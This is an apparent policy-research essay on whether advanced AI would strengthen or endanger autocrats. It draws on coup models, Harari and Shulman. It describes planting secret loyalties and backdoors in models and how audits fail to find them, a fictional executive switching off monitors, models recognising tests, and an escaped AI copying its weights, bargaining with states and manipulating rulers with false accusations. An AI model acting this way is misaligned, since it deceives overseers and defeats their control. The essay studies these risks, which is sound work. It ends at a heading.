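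According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, security forces now protect the public from its government in two ways. They can overthrow a government that does too much harm to the population they are recruited from, or let others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. Automation weakens both restraints, and a state that predicts unrest early enough may also leave its people no chance to revolt. The paper compares such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

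*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why AI officials would appeal to rulers. "If successfully controlled", they would not take bribes, build up their own followings or defy orders on principle. But the paper does not claim that the ruler will necessarily be the one who benefits. In its darker scenarios, politicians as well as citizens lose influence over the state's decisions, and the state comes to serve its own survival.

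Obedience would also help a ruler because of how coups succeed. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan 2025), Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. He says that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most of them join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make the coup look finished. They capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they call the commanders together, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army can be enough, even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old ruler, because finding out what their comrades think is dangerous for them.

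A guard with singular loyalty would have no interest in being on the winning side, so a broadcast from a captured radio station would give it no reason to defect. But it would still have to act to protect the ruler. Davidson told Filan that a plotter could succeed with 10% of AI systems secretly loyal to him if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A cautious developer might well train an AI to stay out of such a crisis. If a ruler acquired that model as his guard, it would stand aside when he needed it, and Paine's account of human armies shows that this can be enough to bring him down.

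### When the ruler did not build the AI

Most of this reasoning holds if the AI is loyal, but it does not show that a ruler could make it loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base much of their optimism on designers' influence over a system's goals, and on what developers might learn about how training forms them. A ruler who shelters an AI is badly placed to make it loyal, because someone else designed and trained it.

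They also argue that a stable regime needs to solve only an easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control something much smarter than its makers. The AI's values would only have to be close to its master's. The regime could also check its systems with slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid everyone else to run faster, less trustworthy systems. Such a ban would require what they call a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power, and few autocrats have anything close to that much power. The ruler of a medium-sized state cannot stop foreign powers from using better AI, and if he hosts a stolen model to keep up with them, he will be reluctant to spend years studying it before using it.

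The testing scheme has a similar gap, because it needs testers as capable as the AI they examine. A ruler who could not have built the AI may have no such people, and his other software may be weaker. His only equally capable testers could be copies of the same model. If the original hides an aim of its own, the copies probably share it and have a reason to pass one another. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that systems test their own copies, but as a way to keep an institution stable when its systems are already basically aligned.

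The ruler could retrain the model. Removing its safeguards would make it more willing to carry out brutal orders, but would not make it loyal to him alone. A model that obeys whoever gives it instructions will also obey the chief of staff. To be loyal only to the ruler, it must recognise him, refuse everyone else, and keep doing so when others lie to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI systems will by default know much less about their circumstances than humans do and be easier to fool. A plotter could tell even a perfectly loyal model that the ruler was dead or had ordered the arrest of his own bodyguards.

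Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who make these arguments, have considered the possibility that alignment fails. They reply that human government would then probably not continue as before, and that misaligned AI systems would more likely end up ruling the world. This is a fair answer to someone who expects AI to change little, but it does not support the claim that the ruler benefits, because he would lose power along with everyone else.

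Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the risk of an AI-enabled coup does not depend on successful alignment, because a leader could use a misaligned AI without knowing it was misaligned. His coup might well succeed until the AI seized power itself. People who want to prevent coups have reason to worry about even a temporary success. But a ruler still faces the guardian dilemma if his AI serves him well only until it can replace him, and he understands its motives less well than those of his generals.

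### Replacing guards who can see it coming

Even if the ruler has a loyal AI, he still has to replace his human soldiers with machines, and the people who would lose their posts are armed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that full automation will not happen overnight, so the guards are likely to have some warning.

The example of the weak outside threat shows the danger. In that example, loyalty paid the guard 95% of his wage and a coup paid 54. Suppose the ruler has raised the wage to 60, which is enough to keep the guard loyal, and then decides to automate. A guard who loses his post gets nothing. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

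| Stage | Chance that the guard loses his post | Chance that a coup succeeds | Loyalty pays | A coup pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan to automate | 0 | 0.6 | 57 | 54 |
| The guards learn of the plan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 28.5 | 54 |
| Some machines are in place | 0.7 | 0.3 | 17.1 | 27 |
| The machines can defeat the guards | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

At the end of the process, the ruler is safer than he has ever been, because a coup is hopeless even though the guards can expect almost nothing from him. Before then, the guards have much to lose by waiting and can still win. The danger is greatest at the start, because the guards' prospects worsen as soon as they hear of the plan, while their strength declines only as the machines arrive. For this guard, even a one-in-ten chance of losing his post would lower the value of loyalty to 51.3 and make a coup the better choice.

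In Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's account of new democracies, soldiers act early for the same reason. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the fear of a coup should keep soldiers' wages high, but this argument is weaker when machines can replace the soldiers. A ruler has a reason to keep paying soldiers only while he needs them, and they know he will stop needing them once his machines can defend him.

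If the guard has an even chance of losing his post, the ruler would have to offer him about 114 to keep him loyal during the transition, which is more than the whole prize for a successful coup. A pension for dismissed officers would be cheaper, but they would have to believe that the ruler would still pay it after they had given up their weapons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in another context that parties who distrust each other could jointly design an AI system to enforce their bargain and give it the power to do so. But the officers could rely on such a system only if it could act against the ruler, and he would then have a guard that was no longer loyal to him alone.

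The ruler could also try to shorten the dangerous period. An AI that watched the officers might detect their preparations before any robot soldier arrived, and so lower a coup's chance of success early on. Secrecy would help, but he would need engineers, barracks and fuel, and officers would notice a new force that did not report to them. He might not have to replace all his soldiers either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, and infer that a leader might need to control only part of an automated army. A modest number of machines around the palace might therefore protect him. Until they are ready, however, a few human battalions could be enough to remove him.

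A ruler might find it easier to start replacing his officers with AI during a war or crisis. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect less scrutiny of military AI in an emergency, and in McMahon and Slantchev's model a grave outside threat makes officers less willing to attempt a coup. But he would need those officers to hold off the enemy while he prepared to dismiss them. If the enemy would spare them or offer them posts, they could let him fall without attempting a coup.

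## The view that power passes to the people behind the AI

Even a ruler who replaced every soldier with a machine would need people to run the machines. An engineer who can retrain the model can change whom it obeys. An operator who writes its standing instructions can tell it to ignore certain names, and a security official who reads its reports before the ruler does can decide what the ruler learns. The original developer, who may be in another country, has already shaped the model's aims. On this view the ruler still has human guards, but there are fewer of them and he understands their work less well than a general's.

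### Secret loyalty and exclusive access

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two ways for the people behind an AI to gain power, besides the open, singular loyalty that a ruler might demand. One is secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power could also plant a secret loyalty.

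A secret loyalty could spread, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A company head who had made one generation secretly loyal to him could order it to make the next generation loyal too, and these systems could eventually reach an army that had never dealt with him. Even careful testing when the army bought them might miss the loyalty, since by then the systems would be working to pass the tests.

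Exclusive access means that only a few people can use an AI's most powerful abilities, such as hacking, strategic planning or weapons design. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to narrow as companies hold back dangerous abilities and as AI replaces the researchers who now need to use the models. An executive could demand unmonitored use by citing productivity, and a head of state could do so by citing national security. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access. For example, a model secretly loyal to a security chief could help the chief fully while deliberately giving everyone else, including the ruler, worse analysis.

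In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may begin without a plot and gradually start using it for their own ends. Corporate abuse normally needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but here the AI would write the persuasive material, look for opponents' psychological weaknesses and plan the scheme. Outsiders might notice nothing, because a company can improve its software without building new data centres. If the armed forces already relied heavily on AI, the group could then hack automated weapons or exploit hidden loyalties in them. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is.

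### A company head who takes power quietly

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives its members' guesses at the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator. The guesses range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems do not seize power themselves. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely, the range falls to between 1% and 10%. It would rise if it also counted small groups who seized power together.

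In the scenario, which begins in July 2027, the head of a fictional company fears that the government will push him aside, and he wonders whether he could make the company's AI secretly loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill and is afraid to ask his engineers. But he has private access to a version of the model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he learns from it that copies of it could do the work if someone switched off certain monitors and opened certain databases. He already has many of the permissions this requires, and he gets the rest from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate spies.

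The copies then retrain the company's systems on corrupted data. The government creates an oversight committee and removes the executive's special access, but too late. Rival companies demand an audit, which finds nothing because the AI can now recognise tests and hack the equipment. The executive could probably stage a military coup, but he replaces the president's advisers one by one instead. The president becomes a puppet who attends the ceremonies after the executive has made the decisions.

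This scenario requires several assumptions to hold at once. One company must be well ahead of the rest, and its head must want power. Developers must be able to give an AI the goals they intend, but there must be no reliable way to check which goals it has. AI Futures acknowledges that these last two assumptions are in tension. It also thinks that a sufficiently worried government could prevent such a plot, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

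Their most important caveat is that the plotter would face the same problem as a ruler whose AI may be misaligned. He could not tell from the outside whether the AI was serving him or using him until it was able to turn on him.

In a state that shelters an AI, whoever held administrator permissions inside the autocrat's security service would play the fictional executive's role. That person would have fewer resources than the executive but might need just as few accomplices.

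### Why a few people may be enough

Some ordinary coups have involved few people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite the 60 troops who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Unlike those soldiers, an engineer who alters a model does not have to act in the open.

Every person a plotter approaches may also report him. Suppose each has a 10% chance of doing so. The plotter then keeps his secret 81% of the time if he approaches two people, 35% if he approaches ten, and about 0.2% if he approaches 60. This overstates the officer's difficulty, because he can order soldiers to a radio station without telling them why. The fictional executive similarly lied to the employees who gave him access. Still, an officer must eventually let a crowd of armed men know what he is doing, and any of them could resist.

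AI companies already employ very few people to check what their systems do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that staff review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside leading companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. Somebody who controlled the monitors could decide which transcripts people read. A dictator's security service would probably have fewer qualified people than Anthropic, so the group he had to trust could be very small.

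These figures are also evidence against the view that power passes to the staff. People who read 50 transcripts a week are not directing what the AI does in the tens of millions they don't read. They could hide a fault in the AI or introduce one, but that does not give them control over most of what it does.

### Planting a hidden aim and finding it

All this assumes that someone can plant a goal in a model and that others will fail to find it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly by building flawed models on purpose.

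The early experiments studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive the training meant to make a model safe. Training the model against its bad behaviour could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. Alexandra Souly and colleagues later found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during the initial training of models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

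In a 2025 test by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, some researchers trained models with hidden objectives, and separate teams with different degrees of access tried to discover what the objectives were. Tools that break a model's internal activity into more readable parts could recover the objectives, but asking the model directly was much less useful. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) puts the success rate of direct questioning at 0% under realistic conditions, while *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls the results mixed.

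Lamerton and Roger's own experiment comes closer to a disloyal guard, because the aim they planted favours a particular person. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models that anyone can download, on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views was considering an act that would benefit a certain politician, and the model encouraged the user. In others, the user showed no such views or the act would benefit a different politician, and the model refused.

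On new conversations of the first kind, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of cases when the user lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% when the politician was someone else. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only the models' outputs.

| What the auditor knew | How often five standard questioning methods found the loyalty |
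|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the situation that sets the loyalty off | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the situation | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

Even when the auditor was told everything, the results were inconclusive. In longer automated audits, the smallest model showed the loyalty in 40% of runs, but the untrained version of that model produced loyal-looking answers in 70%. The auditors did get some evidence by repeating the audit on the middle-sized model with the names of four other politicians, where three of the four scores singled out the right politician.

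The plot was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with harmless ones to about 3% of the total, and the model still learned the loyalty. They then had another AI rate 100 random samples for how worrying they looked. It gave three samples its highest rating, and one of those was poisoned, which would be enough to start an investigation. More careful attackers might defeat this check, because other researchers have passed traits from one model to another through data that looks innocent.

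Auditing does not seem to have become easy with more capable models. Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, notes that the auditing exercises cited in a risk report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not catch a deliberately flawed test model of similar ability. It also doubts that the exercises closely resembled the real assessment.

The loyalties researchers have planted are still much cruder than the one in the AI Futures scenario. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), place secret loyalties on two scales. At the simple end, a fixed signal triggers a fixed act. At the other end, the model looks for opportunities in every situation and judges for itself how to help its master. Lamerton and Roger's models are near the simple end, yet the loyalty was still hard to install. A backdoor with a set phrase and a set reply worked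 every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the full training set to reach 70%.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged in June that models did not yet have the awareness and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might soon. That judgment predates the break-ins by AI agents that companies began disclosing in July. The break-ins show that the agents could act with considerable independence, but not that they were secretly loyal to anyone.

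The experimenters also had complete control over their models' training, so they did not have to get the poisoned data past colleagues and security staff. In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought this would be very difficult with a prominent model. A dictator's technicians might find it easier, since they would alter a single copy in a building where few people could follow their work.

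### What a stolen model may bring with it

A ruler who shelters an AI has to worry about its original developer as well as his own staff. The developer may influence the model's behavior without intending to. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins. A stolen model could likewise defer to its developer without anyone having planned it. If the developer had planned it, as in the AI Futures scenario, the ruler who stole the model would be relying on a system that serves someone else. A foreign intelligence service might even corrupt a model and then let the ruler steal it, though this is conjecture.

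Such an influence might have little effect. A narrow loyalty designed for politics at home may never become active in a foreign dictatorship. Many such loyalties would also need a signal to activate them, which the ruler could try to block by keeping the AI off the internet. But an AI that watches the elite reads their messages, so anyone who can write to a minister could get a signal to it.

The ruler holds the weights, so his engineers could look for a planted aim by examining the model's internal activity, which Lamerton and Roger did not try. Other researchers have detected sleeper agents like Hubinger's this way with fairly simple tools, though nobody knows whether the tools would work on a model trained to evade them. But if the ruler stole only the weights, he would not have the training data, where Lamerton and Roger found the clearest evidence, and he probably would not have a clean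 version of the model for comparison.

The ruler could still test one suspicion at a time. Lamerton and Roger suggest auditing each possible master in combination with each situation that might trigger the loyalty, with 20 audits per pair as an example. Forty possible masters and 50 situations would make 2,000 pairs and require 40,000 audits. People would have to read many of the results, because automated scores did not consistently distinguish the loyal middle-sized model from an ordinary one, whereas labelling by hand revealed the difference. The ruler would therefore depend on the people who chose the suspects and read the transcripts, and one of them might be the hidden master.

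### Guards who can be arrested

The obvious objection is that engineers have no troops. A dozen of them cannot hold a palace against soldiers, and the police could arrest them all in one night. According to *AI Integrity*, insiders at AI companies have legitimate access and know the system well, but they face criminal prosecution if they are caught. A dictator's technicians could expect harsher punishment. They also have families and careers, so the ruler can threaten or reward them as he would any official.

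On this view, the autocrat needs his engineers to tell him whether the AI is sound. If he arrests a general, another officer can command the tanks, but if he arrests the engineers, nobody he trusts can vouch for the AI. Their replacements would have to learn the system from records and tests that the arrested engineers wrote, and any change those engineers had made to the model would still be there.

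McMahon and Slantchev traced real coups to a general who knows how serious the enemy threat is while the ruler has to guess. When the guard is an AI, its engineers know how well the guard itself is working. They also have reasons to slant their reports. They might exaggerate how much work the AI still needs in order to keep their jobs, or hide its faults because they could be shot for them.

Engineers could most easily betray the ruler by doing nothing. An engineer who noticed that the AI had stopped reporting on a certain general could stay silent, and the ruler would struggle to prove that the engineer had noticed. In Paine's account, soldiers let a ruler fall when they expect to do well under the next one. Engineers could often expect the same, since a new ruler would want to keep the AI running. Suppose an engineer has a 0.9 chance of keeping his job after a coup, and the ruler has a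 0.7 chance of surviving if the engineer warns him. If the salary is the same under either ruler, the engineer can expect to earn more by staying silent. The ruler could count on a warning only if his rivals planned to destroy the AI or punish everyone who had worked on it.

None of this lets the engineers govern. They can withhold information from the ruler or mislead him, but someone else has to seize power by force, so they matter most as partners of someone with soldiers. In one of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenarios, a few senior officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army consults. It tells everyone at once that the coup has wide support and is already over, and the officers take the government buildings without serious opposition. Plotters once needed a radio station to spread that kind of message, but in this scenario they would need someone with the technical skill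 to hack the adviser.

The partner might also be the person the ruler relies on to control the engineers. A security chief who can arrest the engineers can also frighten them into working for him. He would then control both the police and the AI's reports, and the ruler would face a worse version of an old problem, a secret police chief with too much power.

The ruler could try to do without technicians. The executive in the AI Futures scenario had no technical skill and used the model itself to do the work. An autocrat with exclusive access could likewise have the AI maintain itself and inspect every change his staff proposed. Fewer people could then betray him, but he would have to rely on the AI's own reports of whether it was sound and, like the executive, would have no way to check them.

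## The view that the AI itself becomes the guard who can depose

An autocrat who can judge whether an AI is sound only by what it reports about itself has in effect taken on another guard whose intentions he cannot check. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks such a guard could take power from him. In 2018 Harari expected AI to obey its masters and strengthen whoever already ruled. By 2024, in his book *Nexus* and a *Wired* essay called *Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms*, he saw dictators as unusually vulnerable to it. He still allows that AI could strengthen dictatorship as a system while endangering the dictator. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about the book, he says AI might make Soviet-style states work better because it could analyse the information that overwhelmed Soviet officials.

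### A subordinate in the palace

Harari points out in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator's greatest fear is a subordinate who becomes more powerful than he is and whom he does not know how to control. An autocrat who adopts a powerful AI acquires such a subordinate.

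Where one person makes all the decisions, whoever controls that person controls the state, so an AI would not have to win over a parliament or an electorate. Harari thinks autocrats are easy to control because they tend to be extremely paranoid. The concubines, eunuchs and counsellors of sultans and Chinese emperors knew how to play on their masters' fears, and he expects that this would be very easy for an AI.

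Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, dismisses the book's alarm about AI as the product of shallow scholarship. However, Svolik's count of leaders supports Harari on how autocrats fall. The claim about manipulation is less well supported, because a list of courtiers who succeeded does not show how many others tried and were executed.

### Tiberius and Sejanus

Harari's chief example is Lucius Aelius Sejanus, who commanded the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the Roman emperor Tiberius. In a passage from *Nexus* that Newwz Space reproduces, Harari writes that an AI could seize power most easily by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius" rather than by breaking out of a laboratory.

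Tiberius left Rome for Capri in AD 26, and Sejanus worked to control access to him. Ancient writers blamed Sejanus for the death of the emperor's son Drusus and the ruin of other relatives who might have succeeded Tiberius. Sejanus could leave the condemning to Tiberius, who wrote to the Senate in 29 to attack Agrippina, the widow of his former heir. In Harari's reading, power had passed to the man who controlled the emperor's information, and Tiberius had become a puppet.

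Yet Sejanus lost. According to the historian Josephus, Antonia warned Tiberius, her brother-in-law, of a conspiracy. In October AD 31 Tiberius had Sejanus executed and gave the guard to another officer, Macro. Tiberius survived because one message got past Sejanus and because someone else could take over the guard. A ruler who relied on a single AI for his information might have neither advantage. The AI would probably read a letter like Antonia's before he did, and he could not quickly replace it by promoting another officer.

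In another respect, the comparison overstates what an AI could do, because Sejanus had several thousand soldiers as well as influence over the emperor. Replacing Sejanus did not make Tiberius safe, either. Tacitus reports that six years later the new prefect, Macro, had the dying emperor smothered.

### The minister accused of plotting

In *Nexus*, Harari also imagines how an AI might manipulate a modern dictator. The AI that runs his security tells him that a senior minister is about to kill him and seize power, and it asks for permission to strike first. He has always trusted the minister and has no time to check. If he refuses and the warning is true, he dies, but if he agrees, he lets the AI decide which of his ministers to destroy. The AI can then use the same method against anyone who warns him about the AI.

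Even a ruler who doubts the AI might act on its accusations. Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a real plot would do him 100 units of harm and destroying a loyal minister would do him 5. He then does better to destroy an accused minister whenever the chance that the accusation is true exceeds 5/105, or just under 5%. He could therefore believe that the AI was wrong or lying 19 times out of 20 and still have reason to follow its advice.

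In another conversation, Harari said that the only thing still missing for an algorithmic takeover was enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. This is a difficulty for his argument, because a ruler who trusts nobody seems unlikely to trust software. But the ruler in the example needs very little trust in the AI, as long as he fears his ministers more than he values them.

The result depends heavily on how much the ruler values his ministers. If the army would resent the minister's death, or the other ministers would conclude they were next, the ruler's loss from a mistaken strike might be 50. He should then act only if the probability that the minister is plotting is at least a third. A ruler whose ministers are hard to replace therefore has reason to ask the AI for proof.

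A reviewer in barcelona.cat's *Nexus* objects that Harari credits AI with an agency and intent it does not have, since it depends on goals that people set. Harari's account of Myanmar in the Spotmedia interview suggests an answer. Facebook set its algorithms the goal of keeping users on the site longer, and the algorithms found by trial and error that hatred and outrage did this best, a method the company had not chosen. Facebook's own research estimated that autoplay accounted for 53% of the videos people in Myanmar watched. A security AI that scored well for each plot it uncovered might similarly learn a method its makers had not chosen, reporting plots that did not exist.

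That would endanger the ministers, and perhaps the ruler, but it would not be a bid for power. To become master of the state, the AI would have to pursue some aim consistently through many separate decisions, as Harari assumes it would.

### An AI that bargains with states

Harari's scenario begins with the AI already serving the ruler. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has described how an AI might reach that position. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed what could follow if developers failed to align their most capable systems.

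Shulman suggested that such an AI could copy out its weights and offer its services to governments that had fallen behind, perhaps an isolated state like North Korea or a great power like Russia or China. In return for advanced technology, it would ask for workers and for physical infrastructure under its own control, such as server farms or the means to build robots. The government would have little reason to trust it, so the AI could start with benefits the government could verify at once. It could add that if the government refused, the leading powers would stay ahead and somebody else might take the deal.

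Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI could plausibly argue that it had never elected the officials who claimed authority over it, that it had no inherent hostility to humans, and that treating its host well would require little of it. An AI with superhuman hacking skills might also know a leader's secrets and whereabouts and convince him that he would die that day unless he cooperated. Shulman also imagined it threatening whole countries with biological weapons.

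The threats require abilities far beyond those of 2023 systems, while the offer requires only an AI that is clearly better than anything the government could build or buy. A weak state is therefore the most likely to accept the offer, and it is also poorly equipped to judge what it is getting.

Shelter would also be valuable to the AI. Shulman pointed out that anyone can store a large model on cheap disks, but running it takes many chips. In his example, the weights fill 80 terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the weights in memory would take about a thousand chips. Server farms that large are easy to identify and, in the early stages, easy to attack. A fugitive AI would struggle to hide one, but a government could supply the building and electricity and defend the site.

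Shulman used the Spanish conquest of Mexico to illustrate what happens to the host afterwards. Small bands of Spaniards had better weapons but too few men to defeat the Aztec Empire alone. They became the centre of a coalition of local peoples who resented Aztec rule and supplied the overwhelming majority of the troops. After the conquest, the Spaniards gradually subjugated their allies too. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which allied with one Indian kingdom against another. Shulman concluded that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, could do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

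A state that sheltered an AI would be in the position of those allies. At first, other powers might attack the state to destroy the AI's computers. Shulman thought that the AI could quickly make its allies too dangerous to attack by improving their weapons and their ability to find targets. But by then the AI would need human allies less, because each one could do more. The host would therefore lose bargaining power with the AI even as its position abroad seemed to grow stronger.

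The same reasoning applies within a single state, although Shulman did not apply it there. An AI that watched the whole elite could make separate offers to the army, the party and the ruler's family. It could warn a minister about the ruler's plans for him as easily as it could report the minister to the ruler, and its choice of whom to warn would decide who ruled.

Shulman did not think any of this was certain. He usually put the chance of a forcible AI takeover of the world's governments at one in four or one in five. That figure does not estimate how often an AI would depose a particular dictator. He warned that propaganda has limits because people resist persuasion. He also called the position of AI systems plotting against their developers "astonishingly difficult". As long as developers keep training and grading them, the systems have to keep producing work that people rate highly,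 including good plans for suppressing an AI rebellion.

This last reason for hope depends on the developers. A ruler who runs a stolen copy without training it further puts no such pressure on it. He could resume the training, but his staff would have to judge the AI's work well enough to notice when it was failing him on purpose.

### A guard that nobody can punish

*Nexus* also points out that nobody can terrorise an algorithm, which matters to a regime built on fear. As Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* puts it, "You can't send an AI to the gulag". *Algorithmic A-Legality* develops the point into a legal theory. States govern people partly by threatening them with sanctions, and authoritarian states are especially practised at this. But no court can meaningfully try or imprison an AI agent, and no interrogator can frighten it into confessing. The article argues that appeals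 to loyalty fail for the same reason. A regime may rely on its servants' sense of honour or sacrifice, but an AI can only simulate these feelings.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* in effect argues that an AI does not face the fixed loss that deters a general in McMahon and Slantchev's model. That goes too far, because although prison would not deter an AI, an AI with any aim may fail to achieve it if somebody erases the AI or cuts off its electricity.

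Shulman gave a better reason to doubt that the threat would work. Training routinely creates and discards copies of a model, so the aims that survive training may include little concern for any particular copy. Such an AI might accept its own destruction if other copies could carry on. The ruler's threat is then strongest when he holds the only copy, and weaker if he stole the model, because its developer still has one.

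*Algorithmic A-Legality* gives two further reasons for expecting AI to make authoritarian states less secure. First, software crosses borders easily, so authoritarian governments that already exploit this against other countries are also exposed to it themselves. Second, AI may put many people out of work, which is dangerous for a regime that justifies its rule by economic growth. By Svolik's reasoning, the anger of the unemployed would also let the guard demand more, and here the guard might be the same technology that replaced them. The article reasons from legal theory and offers no data on regimes. It predicts that states will lose control, but it does not claim that an AI will plot to replace the ruler.

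### From service to dependence

Together, these three accounts suggest how an AI could go from serving a ruler to controlling him, though none of them includes an argument for every step. The AI proves useful, becomes the ruler's only source of information, and helps him destroy the people who might have contradicted it. He then can't govern without it, so it can keep him as a puppet or replace him with someone else.

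| Step | Harari | Shulman | *Algorithmic A-Legality* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does useful work | Argues that it could analyse more than officials can | Argues that lagging states would trade a great deal for it | Argues that states adopt it for growth and efficiency |
| It becomes the only source of information | Assumes it, by analogy with Sejanus | Argues that AI could deceive its developers with false reports, but does not discuss rulers | Does not discuss it |
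| It removes rivals | Illustrates it with the accused minister | Assumes great skill at hacking and making threats | Does not discuss it |
| The ruler depends on it | Assumes it | Argues that a state which refuses may fall behind | Argues that AI becomes hard to withdraw |
| It keeps a puppet or picks a successor | Argues for a puppet from the history of courts | Argues from the fate of the Spaniards' allies | Predicts weaker states, not puppet rulers |

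The least supported step is that the AI becomes the autocrat's only source of information. It is not obvious why a suspicious autocrat would give up his rival agencies, though he might do so gradually. Each time the AI's summary proved better than his officials' reports, he would have less reason to pay for the reports and more reason to think that an official who disagreed with the AI was incompetent or disloyal. But this would happen only if he could tell which account had been right, which would often be impossible when he had crushed a plot in advance.

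Whether the AI kept the ruler as a puppet or replaced him with a successor would depend on his health as well as his obedience. An AI that already controlled him would have reason to keep him alive and in office, since a new ruler might switch it off. When he grew old, it would look for an heir who depended on it as much as he did.

### Whether dictatorships are easier to capture

Harari argues in the Spotmedia interview that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to an AI takeover than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In an authoritarian state it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Philosophy Now likewise notes that dispersed decision-making makes it harder for an AI to gain control.

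Most dictators do not rule so completely alone. An AI that had gained control of Khrushchev would have lost the ruler it acted through when his colleagues removed him in 1964. A junta can replace its leading general and carry on, as Geddes, Wright and Frantz record. Harari's description best fits Svolik's established autocrats, whom Svolik expects to be rare.

Sharing power does not always protect a regime, however. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning over any given official, independently of the others. It captures a lone ruler 30% of the time, but a junta of five officers only 16% of the time if they govern by majority vote, and about 0.2% of the time if each has a veto. If its chance with each official is 80%, it captures the lone ruler 80% of the time and the majority-vote junta 94% of the time, so the junta is easier to capture. Vetoes still help, since the AI wins over all five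 officers only 33% of the time.

Harari's comparison therefore holds for institutions that can block one another, as a court can block a president, but not for every group that shares power. The very persuasive AI he expects could capture a committee that decides by majority more easily than it could capture one man.

The example also assumes that the AI's success with one official does not affect its chances with the next. If the officials all take advice from the same system, one deception may work on all of them. This could happen in a democracy too. *Algorithmic A-Legality* quotes a 2021 statement by the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company, that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". Harari sees a separate danger to democracies, which he thinks would collapse if bots supplied most of the voices in public debate.

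An AI that watched the elite could also weaken the protection that power-sharing gives a dictatorship. Ministers can restrain or remove a ruler who has fallen under an AI's influence only if they can learn one another's views and act together, and the ruler will have installed the AI partly to prevent this. Harari told Spotmedia that even Romania's Securitate, Ceaușescu's secret police, could not follow everyone all the time, though it had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height. Those agents could also warn a minister, or tell the ruler that their chief was lying to him, and a ruler who replaced them with an AI would lose those warnings. Harari's picture of one isolated man might therefore be wrong when the AI arrived but become accurate because the ruler used it as he had intended.

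The ministers may anticipate this, just as soldiers may anticipate being replaced by machines. They could refuse to let the ruler install the system, or insist on receiving its reports themselves. Ministers with real power are the most likely to succeed, so regimes that share power should be slower to adopt such an AI and harder for it to capture. An established autocrat whose colleagues can no longer stop him would be the easiest target. He has the least need of an AI to protect him from them, though he might still want one to protect him from the kind of uprising that brought down Qaddafi.

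## The view that AI sees too poorly to decide who rules

In Harari's story, the dictator destroys a minister because he cannot tell whether the AI's accusation is true. Sceptics doubt that the AI could tell either. Plotters hide what they are doing, officials falsify their records, and frightened people say what the regime wants to hear. A system that works from such material will often be wrong about who is loyal. On this view, a ruler who installs one gains another unreliable source of advice, and armed men still decide whether he falls.

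### Where to set the alarm
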